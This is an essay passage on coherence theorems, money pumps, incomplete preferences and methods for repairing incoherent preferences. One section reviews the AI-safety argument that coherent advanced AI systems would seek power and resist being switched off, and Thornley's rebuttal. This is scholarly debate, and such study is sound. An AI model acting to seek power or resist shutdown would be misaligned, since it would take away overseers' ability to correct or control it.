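# Coherence theorems and the repair of incoherent preferences

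## Preferences, utility and the ways to be incoherent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose given what it wants and believes. Much of the subject rests on a family of results called coherence theorems. Each starts with a few conditions on preferences, called axioms, and links them either to a utility function, which accounts for all the agent's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes, or to safety from avoidable losses. The best known is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

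Many agents violate the axioms, and the theorems don't specify how to correct their preferences. Suppose someone picks x when the options are x and y, picks y when they are y and z, and picks z when they are x and z. No numbers fit these choices, because x would need a higher number than y, y a higher one than z, and z a higher one than x. The agent might well want preferences that numbers do fit, and so might an adviser or the designer of a machine that has to act on those preferences. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) use this example in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* to make the point that spotting the conflict does not reveal which choice to correct. Reversing the choice between x and y yields the ranking y, z, x, reversing the one between y and z yields z, x, y, and reversing the one between x and z yields x, y, z, so each option ranks first under one of the corrections.

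### Preferences, lotteries and numbers

An agent's preference relation, ≽, compares options in pairs, where A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability. For example, pA + (1−p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A sure thing counts as a lottery with probability 1. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by its probability.

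An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

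These utilities can be used to work out what she should prefer in choices she has not yet faced. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375. A 40% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.4, so she should prefer the gamble on Cardiff. The values of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5 instead, Bangkok becomes 4 and the two gambles have expected utilities of 2.5 and 2.6, so she should still prefer the gamble on Cardiff.

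All of this assumes that the traveller compares lotteries by their expected utility, without explaining why she should. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with conditions on her preferences alone.

### The four axioms

Let A, B and C be any lotteries.

- Completeness: the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both. In symbols, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
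- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p between 0 and 1 inclusive, pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for every p greater than 0 and at most 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, never changes which side the agent prefers.

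Preferences are coherent if they satisfy all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, the axioms hold exactly when a utility function fits the preferences. The theorem assumes that the set of lotteries contains every mixture of its members, and that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. The utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. If u fits the preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in where zero lies and how large a degree is. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalised the result so that a computer could check it.

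The completeness and transitivity axioms put the options in a single order, with ties allowed. For a finite list of options with certain outcomes, this is enough to assign numbers, with larger numbers for better options. But these numbers record only order, so their averages do not give a meaningful ranking of gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble ranks higher.

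Continuity supplies the missing distances by giving every middling outcome an exact place between the best and the worst, as Bangkok had its place at 3/4. Independence then lets the agent swap an outcome inside a larger lottery for its equivalent. In the coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, the traveller can replace Bangkok with the 3/4 chance of Cardiff that she likes equally well. This gives her a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, which is the 0.375 of the earlier sum. Without independence, the swap might change how much she likes the whole lottery, and nothing would justify the multiplication.

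### Four ways to fail

A person's preferences are incomplete if she cannot rank some pair of options, such as the destruction of the pyramids of Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. That example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, which also gives an example of cyclic preferences. A shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with one red, one green and one blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because of its red ball and finds their other balls equally attractive. Similarly, she prefers box 2 to box 3 because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of its blue ball. None of these preferences looks foolish on its own, but together they expose her to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off than when she began.

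Independence fails when adding the same component to two options changes which one a person prefers. Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, but prefers a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, because missing out on Cardiff would spoil Amsterdam for her. Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais put forward in the early 1950s.

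Someone's preferences are discontinuous if she would like an extra $10 but would accept no chance of death, however small, to get it. She ranks staying as she is between death and gaining the $10, but no gamble between those two outcomes is exactly as good to her as staying as she is. The gamble is better if it carries no chance of death and worse if it carries any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply, which is that people who claim such preferences would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing carries a tiny chance of death. So people may profess the discontinuity more than they act on it.

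Incoherence in this technical sense does not prove irrationality, and philosophers dispute every axiom, completeness most of all. Some economists hold that preference is simply a disposition to choose, which makes preferences automatically complete, since the agent must end up choosing something. Most philosophers understand preference as a judgement. On that view the agent may have made no judgement about some pairs of options, and many deny that rationality requires one. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps can be filled without violating any genuine requirement, transitivity in particular.

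### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or may not have ranked them. The small-improvement test is meant to distinguish these cases. In Joseph Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or an equally successful one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If she is indifferent between them, she should prefer a slightly improved legal career to the musical one. The improved legal career is better than the original, which ties with music, so by transitivity it is also better than music. If she still does not prefer the improved legal career to music, she was not indifferent between the original two.

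In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that a person who is truly indifferent between two acts will presumably choose whichever one carries a bonus, however small. He admitted that using this as a test of indifference begs the question a little, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

The test also assumes that ties are transitive, which is questionable when the agent is already suspected of incoherence. Suppose each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last. Someone who cannot taste a single grain may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet prefer the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. If a small improvement to one option does not make her prefer it, that is no evidence of a gap in her preferences. Some philosophers also attribute Raz's case to vagueness, on which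 one career is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which. Others attribute it to ignorance about the careers. The test is still useful for showing that an agent who expresses no preference need not regard the options as equal, but it does not settle why she expresses none.

How to fill a gap in an agent's preferences depends on why the gap exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness by how many ways the agent could resolve it. There may be exactly one way, because a little reflection would uncover a preference the agent already had. There may be several, with nothing yet determining which the agent would arrive at. Or there may be none, because the agent cannot weigh the advantages of the two options against each other, in which case filling the gap means inventing a preference.

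One could also leave preferences incomplete. Savage considered allowing incomparable acts and guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley", though he added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later developed a utility theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming completeness.

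### Preferences as a graph

When the options are certain outcomes, a directed graph can represent the whole preference relation. Each option is a point, and an arrow runs from a to b whenever the agent finds a at least as good as b. A single arrow between two points means strict preference, arrows in both directions mean indifference, and no arrow means the pair is unranked. The pseudonymous writer niplav uses these graphs to study how one might make inconsistent preferences consistent.

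Only completeness and transitivity can fail in such a graph. Continuity and independence are conditions on mixtures, and a list of options with certain outcomes contains no mixtures. Such a graph cannot show every lottery, because even two outcomes generate infinitely many lotteries, one for every probability.

Transitivity can fail in two ways. Suppose arrows run from a to b and from b to c. If nothing connects a and c, there is a gap, and adding an arrow from a to c fills it without changing any existing preference. If instead a single arrow runs from c to a, the three options form a cycle. Adding arrows can then restore transitivity only by turning strict preferences into ties, so the agent must give up one of the three preferences to keep the others strict.

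Coherence is rare among the possible graphs. With n options there are n² possible arrows, counting those from an option to itself. Each arrow is either present or absent, so there are 2^(n²) graphs. Only n! of these (n × (n−1) × … × 1) are linear orders, which rank the options from best to worst without ties. For five options, 120 of the 33,554,432 graphs are linear orders. Allowing ties raises the number of rankings to 541.

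### The repair question

A repair is a rule that takes incoherent preferences and returns coherent ones. niplav (2023) argues that such a rule is worth having because agents develop gradually and, if rational preferences have some structure, may well lack it along the way. The four axioms stand in for that structure. niplav chose them for convenience, without endorsing them as the ideal, and hopes that the lessons will carry over to whatever theory turns out to be right.

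In the graph setting, the rule is a function f from graphs to sets of coherent graphs. It returns a set because the original preferences may not determine a single answer, as with the cycle of x, y and z. A good rule should leave coherent preferences unchanged, so that f(C) = {C} for every coherent C, a criterion niplav calls Identity. When the preferences are incoherent, it should keep as much of them as possible.

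The demand to keep as much as possible of the original preferences matters most, because without it a repair could make any incoherent agent indifferent to everything. An agent that finds every lottery exactly as good as every other satisfies all four axioms, with the same utility for every outcome. Replacing all preferences with total indifference therefore always produces coherence, but it violates Identity because it also erases rankings that were already coherent. A rule that leaves coherent preferences as they are and replaces all others with total indifference satisfies Identity. However, if a shopper had one cycle among her Christmas ornaments, this rule would remove all her preferences about everything.

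Savage called total indifference imaginable but uninteresting, and excluded it with a postulate that the agent strictly prefers at least one act to another. niplav excludes it by accepting only linear orders as consistent, which also forbids harmless ties. Neither exclusion solves the problem, because a rule that replaced every incoherent relation with the alphabetical order of the options would satisfy both and be no better a repair than total indifference.

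A measure of how much a repair preserves must penalize added arrows as well as deleted ones, or else count strict preferences directly. Counting only how many of the agent's original arrows survive would give total indifference a perfect score. Total indifference has arrows in both directions between every pair of options, so it preserves every arrow of any graph, even one with cycles. But the arrows it adds turn every strict preference into indifference.

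## What the coherence theorems prove and what they leave open

Most coherence theorems concern which preferences a utility function can describe, not whether incoherent preferences lead to losses. Yet people often cite them when they give the usual reason for making preferences coherent, which is that incoherence leads to losses. A few of the theorems do concern avoidable losses, but they either apply only to beliefs or assume coherent preferences. Money pumps come closest to tying incoherent preferences to losses, but they are arguments rather than theorems.

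### Theorems about representation

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem shows that a utility function fits an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy the four axioms. It takes the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table. Savage's theorem covers choices where the probabilities aren't given, such as bets on a horse race. It starts from preferences among acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world, and derives both the agent's probabilities and the utilities. For example, someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it stays dry must think rain more likely. The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem, named after the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, gives a similar result for preferences among propositions.

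Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that none of these results concerns exploitation or loss. If an agent violates the axioms, no utility function fits its preferences, but the results don't establish whether the agent is worse off for that.

Only a description by a single utility function requires completeness. An agent whose preferences have gaps can still be described by a family of utility functions. The person who cannot rank a legal career against a musical one, for example, can be described by two functions, one that puts law well ahead and one that puts music well ahead. She prefers one option to another when both functions rank it higher, and has a gap when they disagree. A slightly better legal career does not settle her choice, because the functions still disagree. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) derives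 such a family, in general an uncountably infinite one, from axioms that leave completeness out.

### Theorems about loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not. She considers $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same price fair for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back exactly $1. The Dutch book theorem for probabilities shows that a bettor can make a Dutch book from bets an agent considers fair if and only if the agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. A companion theorem shows that agents who revise their beliefs by any rule other than the standard one, conditionalization, are also vulnerable to a Dutch book.

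These theorems connect incoherent beliefs, rather than incoherent preferences, with loss. A person could have coherent probabilities and still prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closer. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Suppose one policy scores 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, a second scores 0 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, and a cautious third scores 1 either way. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two scores 2 on average whatever the weather, so it dominates the cautious policy. No probability of rain would make the cautious policy the best one, because the first policy beats it when the chance of rain is above 1/4 and the second beats it when the chance is below 3/4. As Thornley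 summarises the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a positive probability.

The theorem assumes the scores of 4, 1 and 0. An agent can score the results in each circumstance only if it already has complete and transitive preferences over them. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether agents without such preferences lose anything.

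### The money pump

Suppose a woman prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each strongly enough to pay a fee of 1 for the swap. She owns a. A trader offers her c in exchange for a and the fee, then b for c and the fee, then a for b and the fee. She accepts each offer, so she ends up with a again and is 3 poorer, and the trader can start over. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version in which a dean does this to a new professor with three contracts that trade prestige against salary. At $20 a swap, the professor pays $60 to get back his original offer.

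A good objection to the simple pump is that she would foresee it. Suppose she knows there will be exactly three offers. She can predict that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would eventually leave her with a and a bill of 3. Refusing the second would leave her with c and a bill of 1. She prefers c to a, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore only means paying 1 to move from a to c, which she is happy to do, so she trades once and stops.

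Gustafsson accepts this and builds a pump that works on people who look ahead. The trader again makes up to three offers to the owner of a, but now the dealing ends as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay 1 and keep a.
2. Swap a for b, free of charge.
3. Swap a for c, free of charge.

If she refuses every offer, she keeps a and pays nothing. But she knows that she would accept the third offer, because she prefers c to a. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between b and c, and would take b. This makes the first offer a choice between a minus the fee and b. She prefers a to b by more than the fee, so she pays 1 to keep a, which she already had. Foresight protected her from the simple pump, but here it leads her to pay. Gustafsson can raise the total she pays above $1,000,000 by adding more rounds, provided that small changes in her wealth do not alter her preferences.

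The argument rests on several premises:

- Her strict preferences have some margin, so that if she prefers a to b, she still does after some small cost.
- She predicts her own later choices and trusts herself to choose rationally, at least at points that she can reach without having already made a mistake.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what she can still get from there. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
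- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept for free by refusing every offer.
- Such a series of offers is possible.
- If preferences would force someone into irrationality in any possible situation, they are irrational everywhere.

The last premise makes it irrelevant whether she will ever meet such a trader. Gustafsson uses the pump as evidence that cyclic preferences are themselves defective, not to predict that people who have them will go broke.

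Most of the premises are plausible, but as Mongin (2012) stresses in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, the pump against cycles does not establish transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and b to c, but is indifferent between a and c. This violates transitivity without forming a cycle. If she takes each offer as it comes, a trader can still profit. Starting from c, she pays 1 for b and another 1 for a, then accepts a bonus of 1 to return to c, which leaves her 1 poorer. She accepts because any bonus breaks a tie. If a and c are unranked rather than tied, she might refuse the bonus, and the trader could not complete the pump. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all presuppose completeness, so he must first show that incomplete preferences are irrational.

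### Thornley's case against the theorems

Thornley's target is an argument about artificial intelligence. According to this argument, theorems show that any agent without a utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies, the argument continues, so they will behave like maximisers of expected utility. Many writers on AI safety go on to infer that such systems would seek power and resist being switched off. Thornley rejects the first premise. His case runs as follows:

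1. An agent with a gap in its preferences has no utility function, because completeness is a necessary condition for having one.
2. None of the theorems that people cite implies that such an agent must pursue a dominated strategy. The representation theorems do not concern domination, the Dutch book theorems do not concern preferences, and Wald's theorem presupposes completeness.
3. Money-pump arguments might fill the hole, but they depend on substantive premises that could be false.
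4. The best pumps for the other axioms presuppose completeness, so a pump for completeness has to come first.
5. An agent with gaps can protect itself from every pump for completeness, without ever acting against its preferences.

The first four steps are hard to dispute once one has looked up the theorems. The last carries the weight.

The pump that Thornley has in mind goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone owns a Fabergé egg and cannot rank it against her long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to either one. A trader offers her the album for the egg, then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. Her preferences permit both swaps, and if she makes both, she has paid a dollar for her own egg. But her preferences don't require either swap, so she could also keep the egg, or trade it for the album and stop there.

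Gustafsson agrees that this is a weak pump, since the trader may simply end up with an egg where he used to have an album. His stronger version has four offers, and again the dealing ends once she accepts one. She owns a, and cannot rank a against b even after fees of 1 or 2:

1. Pay 1 and keep a.
2. Pay 2 and keep a.
3. Swap a for b.
4. Swap a for b and pay 1.

This pump assumes that she follows a rule of precaution: she never takes a path that might lead to something worse than the alternative and cannot lead to anything better. At the fourth offer she might choose either b minus 1 or a. The first is worse than b and the second is not better, so she accepts b at the third offer. At the second offer she therefore chooses between a minus 2 and b, and because she cannot rank them, she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could then leave her with a minus 2, which is worse than a minus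 1, or with b, which is not better, so she accepts the first offer and pays 1.

Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. The woman who has given up her egg will not accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album. In the four-offer pump, once she has refused to pay 1 she will not pay 2, and once she has refused b she will not take b minus 1. Since she won't make a bad choice later, she can safely refuse the first offer.

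Thornley proves that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming and that she reasons backwards. Suppose she has turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy rules out B only if she prefers A to B, and it then conflicts with her preferences only if she also prefers B to C. In that case, by transitivity, she prefers A to both, so she would have seen this in advance and taken A.

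The policy needs a qualification for gambles. Someone might turn down a lottery for a better one, win only a poor prize, and then be offered a slightly worse version of the lottery she refused in exchange for that prize. She should obviously accept, but the policy forbids it. Thornley, prompted by a commenter, restricted the policy to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

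Gustafsson would say that the policy violates Decision-Tree Separability. When the woman holds the album and can swap it for the egg minus a dollar, the original egg is gone, and he regards her having once owned it as a sunk cost. Thornley replies that the argument about AI instead requires the premise that advanced agents will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. There is little reason to expect that, since taking those options into account has no downside and prevents losses. So even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires, it would not follow that capable agents will have complete preferences.

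One commenter worried that this defence would work for cyclic preferences too, because someone who has them could also resolve never to complete a pump. But to keep *a* for free in Gustafsson's three-offer pump, the woman with the cycle must at some point refuse an option that she strictly prefers, which the woman with the egg never has to do. A pump is therefore a much stronger argument against cyclic preferences than against incomplete ones. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) reach a compatible conclusion about the small-improvement test in *Small amendment arguments*: the incompleteness that the test detects need not be a problem for rational choice.

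### What counts as a coherence theorem

Many readers objected to Thornley's title. They argued that the theorems he lists exist and have something to do with coherence, and that he can deny there are coherence theorems only because he defines the term narrowly. One commenter compared this to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not hold for every voting system. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had defined a coherence theorem more loosely, as one showing that if an agent is not working against its own goals in some specified sense, we can view it as having some specified kind of consistency.

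By that standard there are plenty of coherence theorems. Thornley is willing to concede the term, but he maintains that the looser formula doesn't help the argument about AI. However one fills in the two blanks, he argues, either no such theorem exists or the theorem is too weak to show that agents without a utility function incur avoidable losses. He seems to be right, although his title provoked the dispute over the term.

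Another commenter tried to supply the missing theorem. The commenter argued that agents with cyclic preferences can be exploited with the ordinary money pump. Agents with gaps can be exploited too, because an agent with no preference between two goods will not object when a trader swaps them in whichever direction benefits the trader. The commenter relied on Wald's theorem for the rest of the proof. But an agent with no preference between two goods need not agree to every swap between them, and one that follows Thornley's policy would refuse the harmful swaps. The same commenter complained that a rock is also safe from pumps, and asked for a powerful agent that lacks a utility function and still avoids domination. Thornley answered that an agent can be as powerful as you like and have a gap between B and A, and also between B and a slightly worse version of A. That meets the request logically,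 but the commenter had wanted to see what such an agent would do.

### Trading towards completeness

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences could do better, by its own standards, if it committed itself to filling them. Wentworth had previously argued that such gaps were harmless.

An agent with incomplete preferences can be modeled as a committee. Suppose John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but anchovy is David's favorite and John's least favorite. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would gain if the two swaps went through together, because they would end up with pepperoni instead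 of mushroom.

A randomized contract achieves this. Suppose that a quarter of the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They gain an anchovy pizza in 1/4 of cases and lose one in 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 of cases, so they eat as much anchovy as before. The only net change is that they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom a quarter of the time, which they both prefer.

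Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers B to A and cannot rank C against either. If no three options are related in this way, a utility function already fits the agent's preferences. They conclude that these gaps in the agent's preferences are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to remove them.

They acknowledge two weak points. The committee ignores later swaps when it votes on each one, but plans ahead when it signs the contract. John and David must also agree about how often each offer will come. I think the voting rule is the bigger problem. Thornley had already observed that an agent that swaps only for things it strictly prefers will miss sure gains. A committee that planned ahead could adopt the same pattern of swaps because both members like the outcome, without ever forming a preference about anchovy.

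Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent that plans in this way never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, whether or not its preferences are complete. The agent compares the plans still open to it and discards those that are worse than others. It never picks a remaining plan that was worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. The result holds under fairly general conditions, including uncertainty.

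Thornley's policy requires an agent that has turned down B for A to act from then on as if it preferred A to anything worse than B. A long history of choices could therefore fill the gaps in the agent's preferences in practice, though it can still be unable to rank A against a slightly improved B. Petersen shows that no filling occurs if no new options turn up, and that if they do, the number of mutually unranked options limits how much can occur. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off the other way. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that this only moves the completion of preferences to the very first step, when the agent settles on a plan.

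The commenter has a point about behaviour, since from then on an observer might not be able to tell the mule from one that prefers hay. But one walk is not enough evidence that the mule prefers hay. The economic theory of revealed preference, which infers preferences from choices, does not allow for gaps in preferences, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related complaint about the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. People must pick one of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable, which can make fully rational people look less than rational.

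The egg and the album show how this could mislead someone trying to repair preferences. Suppose we make the woman choose between every two options. She might pick the album over the egg and the egg minus a dollar over the album, and she would certainly pick the egg over the egg minus a dollar. If we read all three choices as preferences, they form a cycle, and a repair would have to reverse or delete one of them. But only the last choice reflects a preference. The other two fall in gaps in her preferences, so there is no cycle to repair.

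### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection, which Grace (2021) reconstructs and then answers in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to entire histories of the world in which it does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to all others. Such a function exists for any behaviour, so we can't predict how something will behave from knowing only that it maximises expected utility.

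The trick also works on money pumps. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she began, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted the trip. Similarly, the woman who pays 3 to get from a back to a might have wanted just that series of swaps. Thornley makes the point with an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may not be if it cares about sequences of trades.

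So before calling preferences incoherent, one must decide what they are about. Gustafsson's principle is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He thinks it irrational to distinguish between simply having a and having a when one could have kept it for free, so the woman cannot escape the pump by claiming to make that distinction. This seems sensible, but it is a judgement about what people may reasonably care about, and it does not follow from any of the theorems.

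Wentworth and Lorell take another approach in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). They assume that an agent moves from state to state over a fixed number of steps, without any uncertainty, and that only the final state matters. For example, an agent might always stay where it is in a world of three rooms, each reachable from every other in one step. If it starts in the red room, it could have ended in the blue one, so staying is optimal only if red is at least as good as blue. If it starts in the blue room, staying is optimal only if blue is at least as good as red. The same applies to every pair of rooms, so this behaviour is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good. An agent that always heads for the red room, by contrast, is optimal under any values that rank red first.

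The general theorem identifies exactly those policies that are optimal only if every final state has the same value. The proof works backwards from the final states. Each earlier state has the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it, and an optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value available. If such a policy chooses x over y from one position and y over x from another at the same step, x and y must have equal value, and so must the final states it reaches from them. If these ties link all the final states in a chain, the policy is optimal only when all their values are equal. Otherwise, one can order the groups of tied states by the policy's remaining choices and assign them different values in that order, and the policy will be optimal for those values.

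This answers Shah's objection on its own terms, because once only final states have value, some behaviour is optimal only if the agent values all those states equally. The answer depends on that restriction. If the agent may also receive rewards along the way, every policy is again optimal for some set of rewards. A commenter on the toy theorem called the answer true but close to vacuous, and asked why anyone should expect a powerful AI to care only about the restricted set of things that the theorem requires. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent that stays put loses anything. If it cannot rank the rooms, it never ends up in a room that it likes less than another it could have reached.

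### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts Shah's observation but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. And a creature driven by conflicting preferences is incoherent even if an observer can invent a utility function for it.

Her main example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to get morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for evenings only, when it could have had an ordinary membership for $5. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if its underlying preferences are simply for a membership, a better membership and saving money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is giving away money it would rather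 keep and has a reason to change.

According to Grace, this kind of pressure can work in three ways: the agent may reform itself, its designers may prefer a less wasteful agent, or coherent agents may outcompete the others. She guesses that an agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for an elaborate sequence of ball purchases. It would end up much as it began, but less wasteful and so better at getting what it wants.

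That is a reasonable guess, but Grace has no evidence for how strong the pressure is, and she admits that it cannot be overwhelming. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still violate the axioms in Allais's choices. If Thornley and Petersen are right, the pressure may be even weaker for an agent with gaps but no cycles in its preferences, since careful planning would remove the waste without changing the preferences. Grace concludes only that agents have an incentive to become coherent, other things being equal, and may or may not respond to it.

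### What the theorems leave to a repair

The theorems describe the preferences an agent should end up with, and money pumps may give it a reason to adopt them, but neither determines which of its current preferences it should change. An agent with cyclic preferences among three options could stop the pump by reversing any one of the three preferences or by becoming indifferent among all the options.

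The theorems do help to tell when an agent must give up some of its preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only a weaker condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences meet this condition if they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. Petersen cites a result of Walter Bossert and Suzumura that preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they meet this condition. So an agent whose preferences meet it can reach such a ranking just by adding comparisons, while any other agent must give up some of the preferences it already has.

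Even where additions are enough, there are usually several ways to make them. If an agent prefers a to b and has not ranked c, then c could go above a, level with a, between the two, level with b, or below b. Wentworth and Lorell likewise do not establish which of the possible completions a committee would adopt, and they treat the choice as a matter for bargaining among its members.

Settling the ranking doesn't determine the utilities either, since a ranking fixes only their order. If a has utility 1 and c has utility 0, an agent that assigns b a utility of 0.9 should prefer b to a coin toss between a and c, while one that assigns b 0.1 should prefer the toss. Grace believes that the pressure towards coherence is real, but says the right way to correct one's own incoherent preferences seems "complicated and not obviously well defined or existent".

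## Repair by the smallest change to the ranking

An obvious way to keep as much as possible of the original preferences is to choose the coherent ranking closest to them. niplav (2022) measures closeness by edit distance, the number of pairwise preferences that one must delete or add to turn one preference relation into another. The method considers every linear order of the options and returns all those at the smallest distance. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, a fuller study by the same writer, proves several results about which preferences are preserved.

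### Counting the changes

Turning one preference graph into another requires deleting every arrow that appears only in the first and adding every arrow that appears only in the second. No other change is necessary, so the edit distance is the number of arrows that appear in exactly one of the two graphs. niplav originally computed this distance with a slow algorithm for comparing graphs in general, then noticed that counting these arrows gives the same answer.

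The distance from the agent's preferences to a linear order is a sum over pairs of options. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, the pair adds 0 when the linear order puts x above y and 2 when it puts y above x, because reversing the preference deletes one arrow and adds the opposite one. If x and y are unranked, the pair adds 1 for every linear order, because an arrow must be added between them. If they are tied, the pair also adds 1 for every linear order, because one of their two arrows must be deleted. Gaps and ties therefore add the same amount to the distance of every linear order, so the nearest orders are those that reverse the fewest strict preferences.

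The method treats a gap and a tie the same way. Someone who cannot rank a legal career against a musical one and someone who finds them equally good get the same two answers, one with law on top and one with music on top.

Counting deletions more heavily than additions doesn't affect which orders are nearest if the same weights apply to every pair. A reader of niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* suggested making each deletion count for 1.5 times as much, which might seem reasonable if deleting a preference someone holds is a bigger change than adding one she lacks. But every reversal still takes one deletion and one addition, and every gap or tie still adds the same amount to the distance whichever way the method resolves it. The nearest orders change only if some preferences weigh more than others. Another reader thought that any repair of human preferences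 should eventually take account of meta-preferences, people's preferences about which preferences to have, and these could supply such weights.

### Breaking the cycles first

A procedure with two steps leads to the same orders:

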